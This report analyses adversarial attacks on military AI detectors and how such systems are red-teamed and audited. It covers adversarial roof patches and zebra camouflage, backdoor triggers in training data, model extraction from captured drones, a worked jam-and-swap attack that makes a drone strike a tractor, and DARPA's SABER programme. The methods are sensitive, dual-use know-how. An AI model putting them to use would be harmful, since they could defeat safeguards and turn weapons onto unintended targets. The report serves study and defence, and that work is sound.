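In simulation, the same decal had very little effect on detectors. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with an ordinary printed design of the same size, since any object on a roof can confuse a model a little. Against four detectors, the decal's optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. Against three of the four, more than half of the attack's raw success came simply from having something on the roof. Results against segmentation models ranged from under 2 points to almost 60.

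The decal's success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. Against one segmentation model that the attackers knew completely, it worked in 69% of near-vertical views from heights of 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

The researchers then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal, scaling the distances to match real flight. In 21 usable pairs of photographs, the decal never hid the vehicle. It did once in a closer view, which they left out because it was below the range of heights they were testing. Zero successes in 21 trials gives an upper limit of 13.3% on the true rate, at 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the result is consistent with both a useless decal and one that works as well as it did in simulation.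 The 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the same formula gives about 35%.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports much stronger digital results against YOLOv3, an older detector. An optimised patch on the car's roof cut mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and labelling them correctly, from 56% on clean images to 6%. A patch of random colours cut it to 20%, so much of the drop again came from covering the car.

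Their outdoor figures come from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which remains one of the few published tests with full-size cars filmed from above. Both papers therefore report the same field test, so they are not separate confirmations.

Du and colleagues printed roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and strips to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then divided the detector's average confidence that an object was present with the patch by its average confidence without it. For roof patches this ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.746, a fall in confidence of between about a quarter and four fifths, depending on the car, the light and the place. The ground strips had beaten the roof patches in digital tests but did worse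 outdoors, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while ground strips work only if the car stands in the right spot and nothing hides them.

These are large effects, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues knew everything about the detector and designed each patch using images of the street or car park where they would use it. They didn't test a random pattern outdoors, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the patch's design. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. In one example, a car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, which would hide it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2.

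The RAND team found the attack much harder to carry out outdoors than in digital tests, where their patches cut detection to nearly zero on three models. For the outdoor test, they fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through scrub and high desert, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). At low altitude, the patches interfered with the models, which in some frames detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

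Du and colleagues got results at 60 metres, so 30 metres is not a fixed limit. The number of pixels the patch covers in the image and how closely the scene resembles the one the attacker prepared for both matter more than altitude. Two of the three RAND models had no desert images in their training data, which made the test results harder to interpret.

Most other recent work does not include full-size trials. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses only colours and shapes closer to real military camouflage. It reports digital tests against four recent versions of the YOLO detector, but expressly does not claim that the patterns would work in the field. People also easily spot many of the earlier patterns, as *VFACamou* (2026) notes,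 so a pattern may draw a human analyst's attention to a vehicle that the software misses.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning happens before the weapon is in use. In its crude form, an adversary gets enough wrong or misleading examples into the training data to make the model worse overall. Developers have a fair chance of noticing this because test scores drop.

A backdoor is harder to find. The adversary plants training examples that teach the model to behave normally except when a particular trigger is in view. For example, some training images might show tanks with a certain yellow marking but be labeled as containing no tank. A model trained on them may detect ordinary tanks well but miss any tank with the marking. The manual requires an independent test set, but even one carefully kept from the developer would not reveal the backdoor unless it happened to include tanks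 with the marking.

*BadDet+* (2026) traces four kinds of detector backdoor to earlier research. The trigger can make an object vanish, make a non-existent one appear, change one object's label, or change every label in the scene. In a weapon, the first would hide a tank, the second would create a phantom one, the third would make a tank pass for a tractor, and the fourth would cause general confusion. Someone could also make the detector label civilian vehicles as military ones, to draw fire onto them.

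Many early triggers were digital marks that researchers pasted into images, and they work poorly in real scenes. Newer work uses ordinary objects. *DETOUR* (2026) trains the backdoor on a mug photographed from many sides and placed at many sizes and positions, so that a real mug can set it off at varying distances. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on detector backdoors as at an early stage. The published demonstrations involve everyday objects and traffic signs rather than weapons.

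*FIGhost* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, points out that a physical trigger works on every system that passes it and that someone has to remove it afterwards. These drawbacks would matter less to an army that wanted to hide all its tanks all the time than to a criminal with one road sign. But the army would be showing its trigger to every enemy camera, and one captured tank might reveal the secret.

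An adversary needs access to the data, the labelling or a supplier to plant a backdoor, but weaker forms of poisoning may need no access. If engineers retrain a model on footage from the front, the adversary partly decides what that footage shows. When analysts mistake inflatable tanks for real ones and label them "tank", the next version of the model trains on the wrong labels.

### Copying the model from a captured drone

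Evasion is easiest for an attacker who has the target model, which researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, so they have to build a substitute, design the pattern against it and hope the pattern also fools the target. An attacker can gain white-box access, or something close to it, through extraction, which involves sending the system many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. This would be very hard to do to a weapon in flight, but an attacker who has captured a drone can query it on a bench as many times as they like.

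Captors can also learn about a model by measuring the processor's power use and radio emissions, side channels that vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running AI inside machines. They could easily tell which of 15 well-known network designs it was running. The design doesn't include the parameters, which hold what the model has learned. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports recovering parameters too, from the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano.

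That falls short of a complete copy. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), nobody had yet demonstrated the recovery of every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. The methods come from attacks on encryption keys, and model parameters present difficulties that keys do not. But if a drone's maker left the model file unencrypted in storage, the captors could copy it directly.

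Zhang and colleagues tested how much a stolen model helps an attacker, using a simple classifier that sorted small pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy. With full knowledge of the model, their attack cut accuracy to 8%. With neither the model's design nor its training data, it still cut accuracy to 18%, when blind guessing would score 10%. Keeping the model secret therefore gave very little protection in that test. The researchers caution that results will differ from model to model, and the attack changed pixels directly, so a printed pattern might well depend more on exact knowledge of the model. Even if knowing the model adds little, an adversary who captures a drone can drive real vehicles past it, under real nets and paint, and see which ones it misses.

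### Decoys, paint and jamming as the cheaper choice

The RAND study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. An opponent has to know a good deal about the model, can't choose the angle or distance of the camera, and often has a cheaper method that works better. The team estimates that to work against distant surveillance aircraft, a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which rules out hiding anything mobile.

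In its experiment with sound, simpler methods did more harm than a carefully optimised attack. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on clean Mandarin recordings. The optimised attack lowered this to 70%, adding static to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. A 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, was enough to seriously reduce accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the optimised attack, which was designed against transcription software rather than speaker identification.

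AI hardly changes the enemy's options against radar, either. Someone with the right transmitter can insert false objects into a radar image, and these fool human analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues see no reason for an enemy to limit itself to interference that fools only the software.

Armies do spend money on older methods such as decoys and camouflage. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese companies that market radar reflectors, smoke generators, inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage that works in visible light, infrared and radar as ways to counter AI. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, cites American studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and concealment greatly reduced correct attacks on targets, especially when combined with decoys. It also cites a Chinese military claim that decoys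 can raise survivability by up to 40%.

Figures from the war in Ukraine are harder to use because armies exaggerate their successes. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot air defence systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, when Ukraine had received only seven batteries. The institute treats this as proof that decoys work. Decoys probably explain some of the excess, but the claims alone don't show how much.

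In June 2026 Russian trucks began to appear in zebra stripes. The stripes are an attack on the AI model in a drone, and they require only white paint, with no access to the model and no optimisation. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make a truck unlike anything in the classifier's training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until engineers retrain the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that much depends on the quality of the drone's sensors and whether it also has a thermal camera. These assessments are expert opinion, without hit rates for striped and plain trucks. The effect is also limited for now because people still fly the battlefield drones remotely, according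 to the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

RAND makes a convincing case about hiding vehicles from cameras high overhead, but it did not study decoys optimised to fool a model. A pattern that makes a cheap dummy look like a tank to software could be more useful to an enemy than one that hides a real tank. RAND's case also applies less well to small attack drones. As a drone homes in on a truck, the pattern grows to fill much of its view, and both the RAND and Shrestha experiments found that patterns worked best at close range.

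RAND calculates that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a video at 30 frames a second would still give a correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to follow the vehicle. The calculation assumes, as RAND states, that errors in different frames are independent. That assumption is questionable, because neighbouring frames are almost the same picture, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The correct detections would then come in clumps with long gaps between them.

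### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training. Engineers generate attacks during training and teach the model the right answer to each, to minimise its error on the worst input an attacker could find within the limit ε. This lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In a much-cited experiment from 2017, Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. With normal training, it classified about 95% of clean images correctly, but almost none under attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to about 87% and raised accuracy under a strong attack to 46%. The defended model therefore made more than twice as many mistakes on clean images and still misclassified more than half of the attacked ones. Later methods have improved on these numbers without removing the trade-off.

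Training against one known trick can work much better. Zhang and colleagues simulated placing metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots on radar, on top of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on such scenes. The 56% is for vehicles with reflectors, so it doesn't show whether retraining made the detector worse at finding vehicles without them.

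Input checks are meant to detect or disrupt an attack before it reaches the model. In the RAND tests, shuffling the pixels made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%, because it also destroys the shapes the model relies on. Another idea was to keep spare models in case an enemy stole the one in use. The team made the spares by splitting the training data three ways, and each was weaker as a result. Under a black-box attack they scored 10% to 12%, against 18% for one model trained on all the data. Running the same image through models at several sizes looks more promising, since a pattern tuned to one scale often fails at another. Woo and Lee suggest checking video for odd changes in an object's scores from one frame to the next.

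Sensor fusion combines cameras with other sensors, such as radar or heat detectors. This helps because a printed patch doesn't change a truck's radar echo. But the designer has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree, and a rule that makes hiding harder also makes decoys easier. Suppose a camera and a radar each find 90% of tanks, and their misses are unrelated. If the system requires both to agree, it finds only 81%, and an enemy can hide a tank by fooling either sensor, though a decoy has to fool both. If it accepts a detection from either, it finds 99%, but it also has the false alarms of both, and a decoy has to fool only one.

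Sensor fusion can also fail with no enemy present. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement each time.

According to SecurityWeek, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned developers that no foolproof protection for AI systems exists. Much therefore depends on how fast an army can respond once an attack works. RAND estimates that a software update takes hours and training staff takes weeks, but could not put a number on how long it takes to notice the attack. An army can discover that it hit a decoy when the next day's pictures show a wrecked dummy, but a tank that the software missed leaves no detection to check.

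## How is an AI-enabled weapon red-teamed?

The Pentagon has an established sequence for testing a system's cybersecurity, which starts with the security requirements and ends with testers attacking the system as an enemy would. In March 2025 it had no equivalent for AI. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that "operational AI red-teaming" did not exist. Bastian, an Army officer, manages SABER for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, so he had a programme to promote. The RAND team had already driven a patched Jeep through the desert, but they were testing detectors, not a complete weapon operated by a crew.

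A full exercise has to combine research on models with cyber testing and electronic warfare. Suppose an army wants to red-team a small attack drone. A detector on board finds and labels vehicles, and a tracker follows each one from frame to frame. An operator with a tablet chooses which vehicle to attack, and the drone flies into it. Because the operator selects the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon.

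### Harm, opponent and safety limits

The team begins by choosing the harm it will try to cause. Making the drone miss a tank and making it hit a tractor require different attacks, and a team told only to "fool the AI" may stop at whichever is easier. In this example, the team has to make the drone strike a vehicle the operator did not choose.

The team then decides what the imagined opponent has and knows. In this case, the opponent has captured a drone of the same type, owns a printer and a commercial radio jammer, and has a month to prepare. A team that also had the designers' files might spend its time on weaknesses this opponent could never find, while a team that knew less might miss weaknesses that a captured drone would reveal. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes planned experiments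 at four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box. The last presumably means that the attackers cannot even query the model. Running the same attack at several levels would show how much an army gains by keeping its model secret.

Finally, the testers and the drone's owners agree on rules of engagement, which list what the team may touch and who can stop the exercise. The drone carries a dummy warhead and the target vehicles are remote-controlled. The jammer has to be too weak to affect civilian aircraft. Because the team plans to jam the radio link, the owners also need another way to end a flight, such as a timer that cuts the motors.

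### From the bench to the range

The team attacks the detector alone in a bench test, where a computer can try thousands of altered images overnight. If the detector normally labels 3% of tractors as tanks and printed patterns raise this to 5%, the team records a modest weakness.

Next, the team connects the drone's real computer to a simulator that feeds it artificial video and responds to its steering commands. This is called hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and it can expose timing faults, such as a processor that overheats and starts to skip frames. The computer flies 500 simulated attacks, with a perfect radio link and a script in place of the operator. In nine of them, the tracker jumps from the chosen vehicle to another. The script cancels the attack each time, as a trained operator would, so the simulation records nine cancelled attacks and no strikes on the wrong vehicle.

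On the range, the team attacks the whole system, with real weather, vehicles and operators. This is how DARPA wants its own exercises to work. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, attackers start without passwords, model parameters or backdoors installed in advance. In the drone example, the team tries the following attack:

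1. The operator selects a tank, which the tracker has numbered 7, and approves the attack.
2. The red team jams the radio link as the drone starts its approach. The drone flies on, because its designers wanted it to survive short losses of signal.
3. The tank drives behind a barn, and a tractor that the red team kept waiting there drives out. The tracker gives the tractor the number 7.
4. The detector correctly labels the vehicle as a tractor. But the software checks the label only when the operator selects a target, so nothing stops the attack.
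5. The drone hits the tractor.

Each component met its specification. The detector was right, and the tracker made no more errors than its designers had allowed. Ignoring a short loss of signal was also reasonable, since otherwise any cheap jammer would defeat the drone. The simulation had recorded the tracker's jumps, but they looked harmless while someone could always cancel. A simulator with an unreliable link could also have exposed the fault, if its designers had thought to combine a jammed link with a tracking error. On the range, people produced that combination by experimenting with a jammer and a tractor.

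The team's report should let engineers replay the attack, and should state what equipment it took and how often it worked, say in 4 of 20 attempts. The engineers then change the software so that the drone checks the label again after any gap and breaks off if the label has changed. This protects the tractor, but the enemy can now save a tank by briefly making it look like something else. In the retest, the team repeats the old attack, tries to exploit the change, and flies ordinary missions to count how many valid strikes the drone now abandons.

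The Pentagon's written advice on adversarial testing is thin. Its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives the subject about two pages. The guidebook recommends repeating vulnerability tests with varied attacks as testers learn more about the system, simulating realistic enemies, checking that layers of defence work against several kinds of attack, and working out how each weakness would affect a mission. It warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong and that repeated attacks wear out equipment. The only resource it lists is a 2018 paper on generating simulated tests for self-driving vehicles. Like Manual 5000.101, the guidebook sets no minimum for the attackers' access or time, and no pass mark.

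Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department recommends that dedicated red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service, partly because many of the worst failures are rare. It acknowledges that this may disrupt normal operations.

### SABER

DARPA started SABER in 2025 to build a red team that others could copy. The programme covers physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare (PACE) attacks. Bastian's slides mark eight places to attack, including the scenery in front of the sensors, the database of training images and the link that delivers a new model. In one example from the call for proposals, an intruder poisons the retraining data so that the model fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

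SABER has two nine-month exercises. The first uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the attackers try to reduce its average speed. The second uses small helicopter-type drones on reconnaissance and strike missions, and the attackers try to make the missions fail. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week. The attackers use only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and add contractor-built tools in the later ones. A person supervises the vehicle or drone, and the attackers can also succeed by degrading that person's decisions. SABER excludes language models and work to make the systems more robust, although the attackers will share what they learn with the systems' owners.

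Attacks count only if they work through the AI. Breaking into the ground vehicle's computer to falsify its sensor data counts, but taking over the steering directly does not. The restriction makes sense for a programme about AI, since the Pentagon already has cyber tests for the rest. But a real enemy would take whichever route was easier, and testers won't learn from the results whether the AI is the vehicle's weakest part.

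DARPA scores the attackers with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the θs are weights that add up to one. DARPA wants the score to rise 10%, 20% and then 40% above the baseline over each exercise.

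Suppose performance (P) has a weight of one half, and time (T) and cost (C) a quarter each. In the baseline experiment, an attack leaves the drone with 80% of its normal success rate, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the team later repeats the attack with T and C at 0.2, the score is 2. The team has reached the 40% target although the drone fails no more often than before. This is partly reasonable, because enemies are more likely to use a cheap attack. But a team that did nothing would also score 2, because P would be 1 and T and C would be zero. DARPA left the scaling of time and cost until after the baseline experiments and can adjust the weights, so it can probably avoid such results. Still, the score measures the attackers' progress and can't serve as a safety rating for the drone. It also treats a drone that strikes a tractor and one that flies home without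 attacking as the same failed mission.

A rising score wouldn't prove that the new tools work either, because by the ninth month the attackers would also have had eight months to learn the system. Separating the two effects would require a second team with the same practice but only the old tools.

The known contracts are small by military standards, though there may be others. BAE Systems received one worth up to $3.9 million, which drew 51 bids according to HigherGov (2026), a federal contract tracker. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

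The BAE contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028. If DARPA counts its 24 months from February 2026, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and lasts until February 2027, and the drone exercise follows from March to November 2027. On that timetable, the attackers could have finished at most three of the eight experiments by early December 2026, none of them with a drone. The public may not learn much from the experiments, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything that contractors want to publish.

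### Crowdsourced exercises

The Pentagon has also invited large groups of people to red-team AI, though not weapons. In early 2024 its AI office ran a "bias bounty", which paid members of the public to find biased output from a language model. In January 2025 it reported on a pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. A crowd can therefore produce many leads quickly, but the total doesn't measure how often the models made errors or how many of the findings were serious.

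The method would be hard to transfer to the drone, because the attack with the tractor required a range, a jammer and permission to use it, whereas anyone with a browser can question a chatbot. When a prospective bidder asked whether SABER could use a distributed crowd, DARPA replied that on-site work would make this difficult. A crowd could still help with bench tests, for instance by suggesting objects that a detector might mistake for a tank.

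### STPA and the search for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find faults like the one with the tractor without a flight or an opponent. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions.

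Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, illustrate this with a drone that breaks off its landing when it has too little fuel to try again. The drone has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates the wind from its sideways slip at altitude and wrongly concludes that landing is unsafe. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he or she expects a normal landing and doesn't order the drone to land until it is too late. No component has failed, but the operator and the software are working from different information, and neither detects the mismatch.

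Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the method on the XQ-58A. In July 2023 it became the first drone in the military's largest size class to fly under the control of machine-learning software. The developers had trained the software's neural networks by trial and error in simulation. Bowers and Thomas began their analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews were complete. They treated the neural networks as a black box that might do anything at any time, and asked whether the surrounding safeguards could handle whatever it did.

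The safeguards would often not have protected the aircraft. Limiters kept each of the network's commands within a safe range but did not block dangerous combinations of commands. They also did not account for earlier commands, so the network could have swung the aircraft back and forth more and more violently. Another safeguard switched the network off if the aircraft flew too fast or too low, but its limits were hard to change, so the team could test it only by flying the aircraft to the actual speed and altitude limits. The remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control.

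According to the Department of Defense, the analysis found 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The work took three sessions totalling 11 days, including training. These numbers are good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot. They don't show how many accidents the changes prevented, because STPA doesn't estimate how likely or severe a failure is. No second team looked for the same faults by another method, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was not a neutral judge of its value. The aircraft's design was already fixed, which limited what the team could do about the findings, and Bowers and Thomas describe some of the remedies as "band-aids". They recommend doing the analysis during design.

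Unlike red teaming, STPA also covers unsafe commands that no enemy caused. For the attack drone, an analyst could list "continues the attack after losing the approved vehicle" as an unsafe control action and work out on paper that the label check was missing. But the analyst wouldn't know whether a jammer could trigger the fault, or in how many of 20 attempts. A red team can find that out, and it may also use something that nobody put in the diagram, such as a maintenance laptop. It makes sense to do STPA first and give the red team the results as a list of harms to try to cause.

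### Operators, organisations and cyber teams

Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that work on the security of military AI had been "overly focused on the model". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a broader criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They trace red teaming to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used red pieces for the enemy. They say its purpose was to challenge a plan's assumptions, but that AI companies have reduced it to finding bad outputs from models they have already built. They want red teams to examine a system from the decision to use AI through to the system's retirement, and to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field as well as engineers.

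A red team testing a drone that detects vehicles would start before the drone is built, by asking whether the unit needs automated detection or whether operators could find the vehicles themselves. Later, it would check who can change the detection threshold and whether anyone would notice a change. On the range, it would give operators a realistic workload, with false alarms and a commander who wants a quick answer. It would also check what the unit does after a mistaken strike, including whether anyone withdraws other drones that use the same software.

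The argument is convincing where people are part of the weapon's safeguards, as the operator was in the drone attack. But Majumdar and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, and they rely on history and earlier literature and ran no trial of their own. They don't show that broader teams find more serious faults for the same money. A remit that runs from conception to retirement also has no natural limit, so a programme office could count meetings as red teaming without ever flight-testing the weapon against a jammer. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating this work is hard, that suitable tools still have to be developed, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI.

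Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, are more confident that they transfer, and propose merging AI red teaming with cyber red teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. The counts probably exaggerate the gap, since they cover only published work and military teams publish little. Even so, an enemy can exploit a weakness in either kind of component, whichever team was meant to test it.

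A merged team could break into the maintenance laptop, copy the detector, design a pattern to fool it and jam the link while the pattern is in view. It would work under one set of rules of engagement and write one report. It could also ignore the detector if stealing the operator's password were easier, which SABER's rules don't allow.

Sinha and colleagues discuss the opposing view that AI is different enough to need its own teams and its own system for reporting flaws, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For example, programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but researchers have studied altered images for over a decade without finding a general fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as one family of weaknesses in modern processors, and that engineers manage them by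 adding protection around the weak part. The drone's second label check is this kind of protection. The team would close its report on the tracker fault once the repair passed the retest, but leave the entry on printed patterns open, with a note on how much harder each added safeguard makes an attack.

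## What does a vulnerability audit examine, and what have audits found?

The red team in the drone example needed a range, a jammer and a tractor to discover that the software checked a vehicle's label only once. An auditor might have found the same fault by reading the source code. Audit findings depend heavily on how much access the manufacturer allows.

### From source code to software updates

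In static analysis, a tool scans source code, the text that programmers write, without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. For example, it might flag that the drone's radio software copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length, which could let an attacker overwrite the drone's instructions by sending an overlong message. These tools raise many false alarms, which people have to sort. They also wouldn't flag the missing label check, because that code does what its designers intended. To find it, someone has to compare the code with what the drone is supposed to do.

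In fuzz testing, the auditor feeds the software huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 gives fuzz testing and differential testing as examples of up-to-date methods. In differential testing, testers run the same inputs through similar programs and look for disagreements. This is useful when a developer has compressed a detector to fit the drone's small computer. If the original model labels a vehicle as a tractor and the compressed one labels it as a tank, the compression may have made the detector less accurate. Fuzzing reveals less about the detector, because mislabeling a tractor doesn't make the software crash.

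Most software contains components from other suppliers. Auditors therefore ask for a software bill of materials, an inventory that lists each component's name, supplier and version, and which other components depend on it. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free and very widely used logging component. Organisations with good inventories could look up which of their systems contained it, while others had to search system by system. An inventory for AI should also list the datasets and any ready-made model the developers started from, since many detectors begin as public models trained on ordinary photographs. The inventory helps only with flaws that somebody has already reported, and suppliers can leave things out.

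Auditors check records of who collected and labelled the training images and who could change them afterwards. Checking a sample of labels is a weak substitute for these records. If an adversary has planted 50 mislabelled images in a set of 100,000, an auditor who examines 1,000 images at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50. If the auditor did see one, its wrong label would look like a clerical error.

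The auditor calculates the finished model file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. If the file on the drone has the same hash as the file the testers approved, the drone carries the approved model, though that model may have been faulty from the start. The file format also matters because some common formats for saving models can contain program code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file.

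The rest of the audit covers ordinary computer security, but an attacker who finds a weakness here may not need to fool the model. The auditor checks who can change the detection threshold, whether the system logs the change, and whether the person who made it could delete the log entry. The auditor also tries to install an update without a valid digital signature to check that the drone rejects it.

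### Full access, queries and documents

An auditor may have access to the whole system, may only be able to send it inputs and look at the outputs, or may have only the developer's documentation.

| Item | Full access | Queries only | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Static analysis, fuzzing, reading by experts | Fuzzing through the normal inputs | Developer's account of its own checks |
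| Outside components | Comparison of the inventory with the actual software | Occasional clues, such as error messages | The inventory as supplied |
| Training data | Origin records, labels, overlap with test data | Very little | Data card |
| Model | Hash, parameters, white-box attacks | Error rates on the auditor's own images, black-box attacks | Model card and developer's test results |
| Access controls and logs | Settings, and whether they work | Whatever an ordinary account can reach | Written policy |
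| Updates | Attempts to install a tampered update | Usually nothing | Description of the signing procedure |

Buyers often get only query access because they buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies the model's outputs on an ongoing basis. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most of the contracts it examined in depth were for services. A vendor that hosts the model could replace it after the audit, and an auditor who can't calculate the model's hash would have to detect the change from the outputs.

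In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. For certain simple kinds of network, they showed that even an auditor with all the parameters and the training data couldn't detect such a backdoor. They did not show this for the kind of detector that a drone would carry. Still, a clean audit is weaker evidence about a learned model than about hand-written code, so it matters who trained the model and on what data.

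Documents are even weaker evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018, describes officials at one defence agency who were confident that their systems were secure but offered a list of security controls instead of test results. In another case, a weapon system had controls that limited what each user could do, which would have looked fine on such a list. But the system sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

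### Trade secrets and data rights

Vendors often treat source code, training data and trained parameters (also called weights) as trade secrets, with some reason. A detector may cost millions of dollars to train, and anyone with a copy of the weights gets most of the benefit. Programme offices want rights to this material partly so that other companies can compete for the next contract, which is what vendors fear. Each extra copy also gives an enemy another chance to steal the model.

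The government's authority to inspect a system depends on the rights it bought, and those can depend on who paid for the development. A company that built a detector with its own money is in a strong position to sell only permission to use it and keep all other rights.

Manual 5000.101 tells testers to seek access by contract to the data, parameters and training settings, as well as the developer's computing environment, the network where it tracks versions, its assurance documents, and emulations (programs that imitate the system's hardware or software). The manual also makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that testers have the relevant datasets and models, and the data rights they need to evaluate them.

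An auditor could examine the model on the vendor's computers without taking a copy. This would meet most of the vendor's objections, although the auditor would have to trust the vendor's equipment. The manual also excludes models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so it wouldn't secure access to neural networks like those that flew the XQ-58A.

In its 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed described data ownership and intellectual property as a challenge. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which uses Maven to find potential targets in imagery, lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff held a two-day meeting on data rights but still wanted more training on how to write data-rights clauses. Maven's early contracts lacked the requirements that officials needed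 to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership and requirements for AI.

A vendor that controls a system's software can ask for high fees. For the Army's XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with AI-assisted targeting, proposals included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected them. A sample of 13 can't show how common such problems are, but the Pentagon was poorly placed to learn from them because its policies didn't require officials to record lessons from AI purchases, which it has agreed to change.

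### Weapon tests since 2012

GAO's 2018 report remains the fullest public account of what testers find when they attack American weapons through their software. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found mission-threatening weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing. Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or free software with the default passwords unchanged, which testers looked up on the internet.

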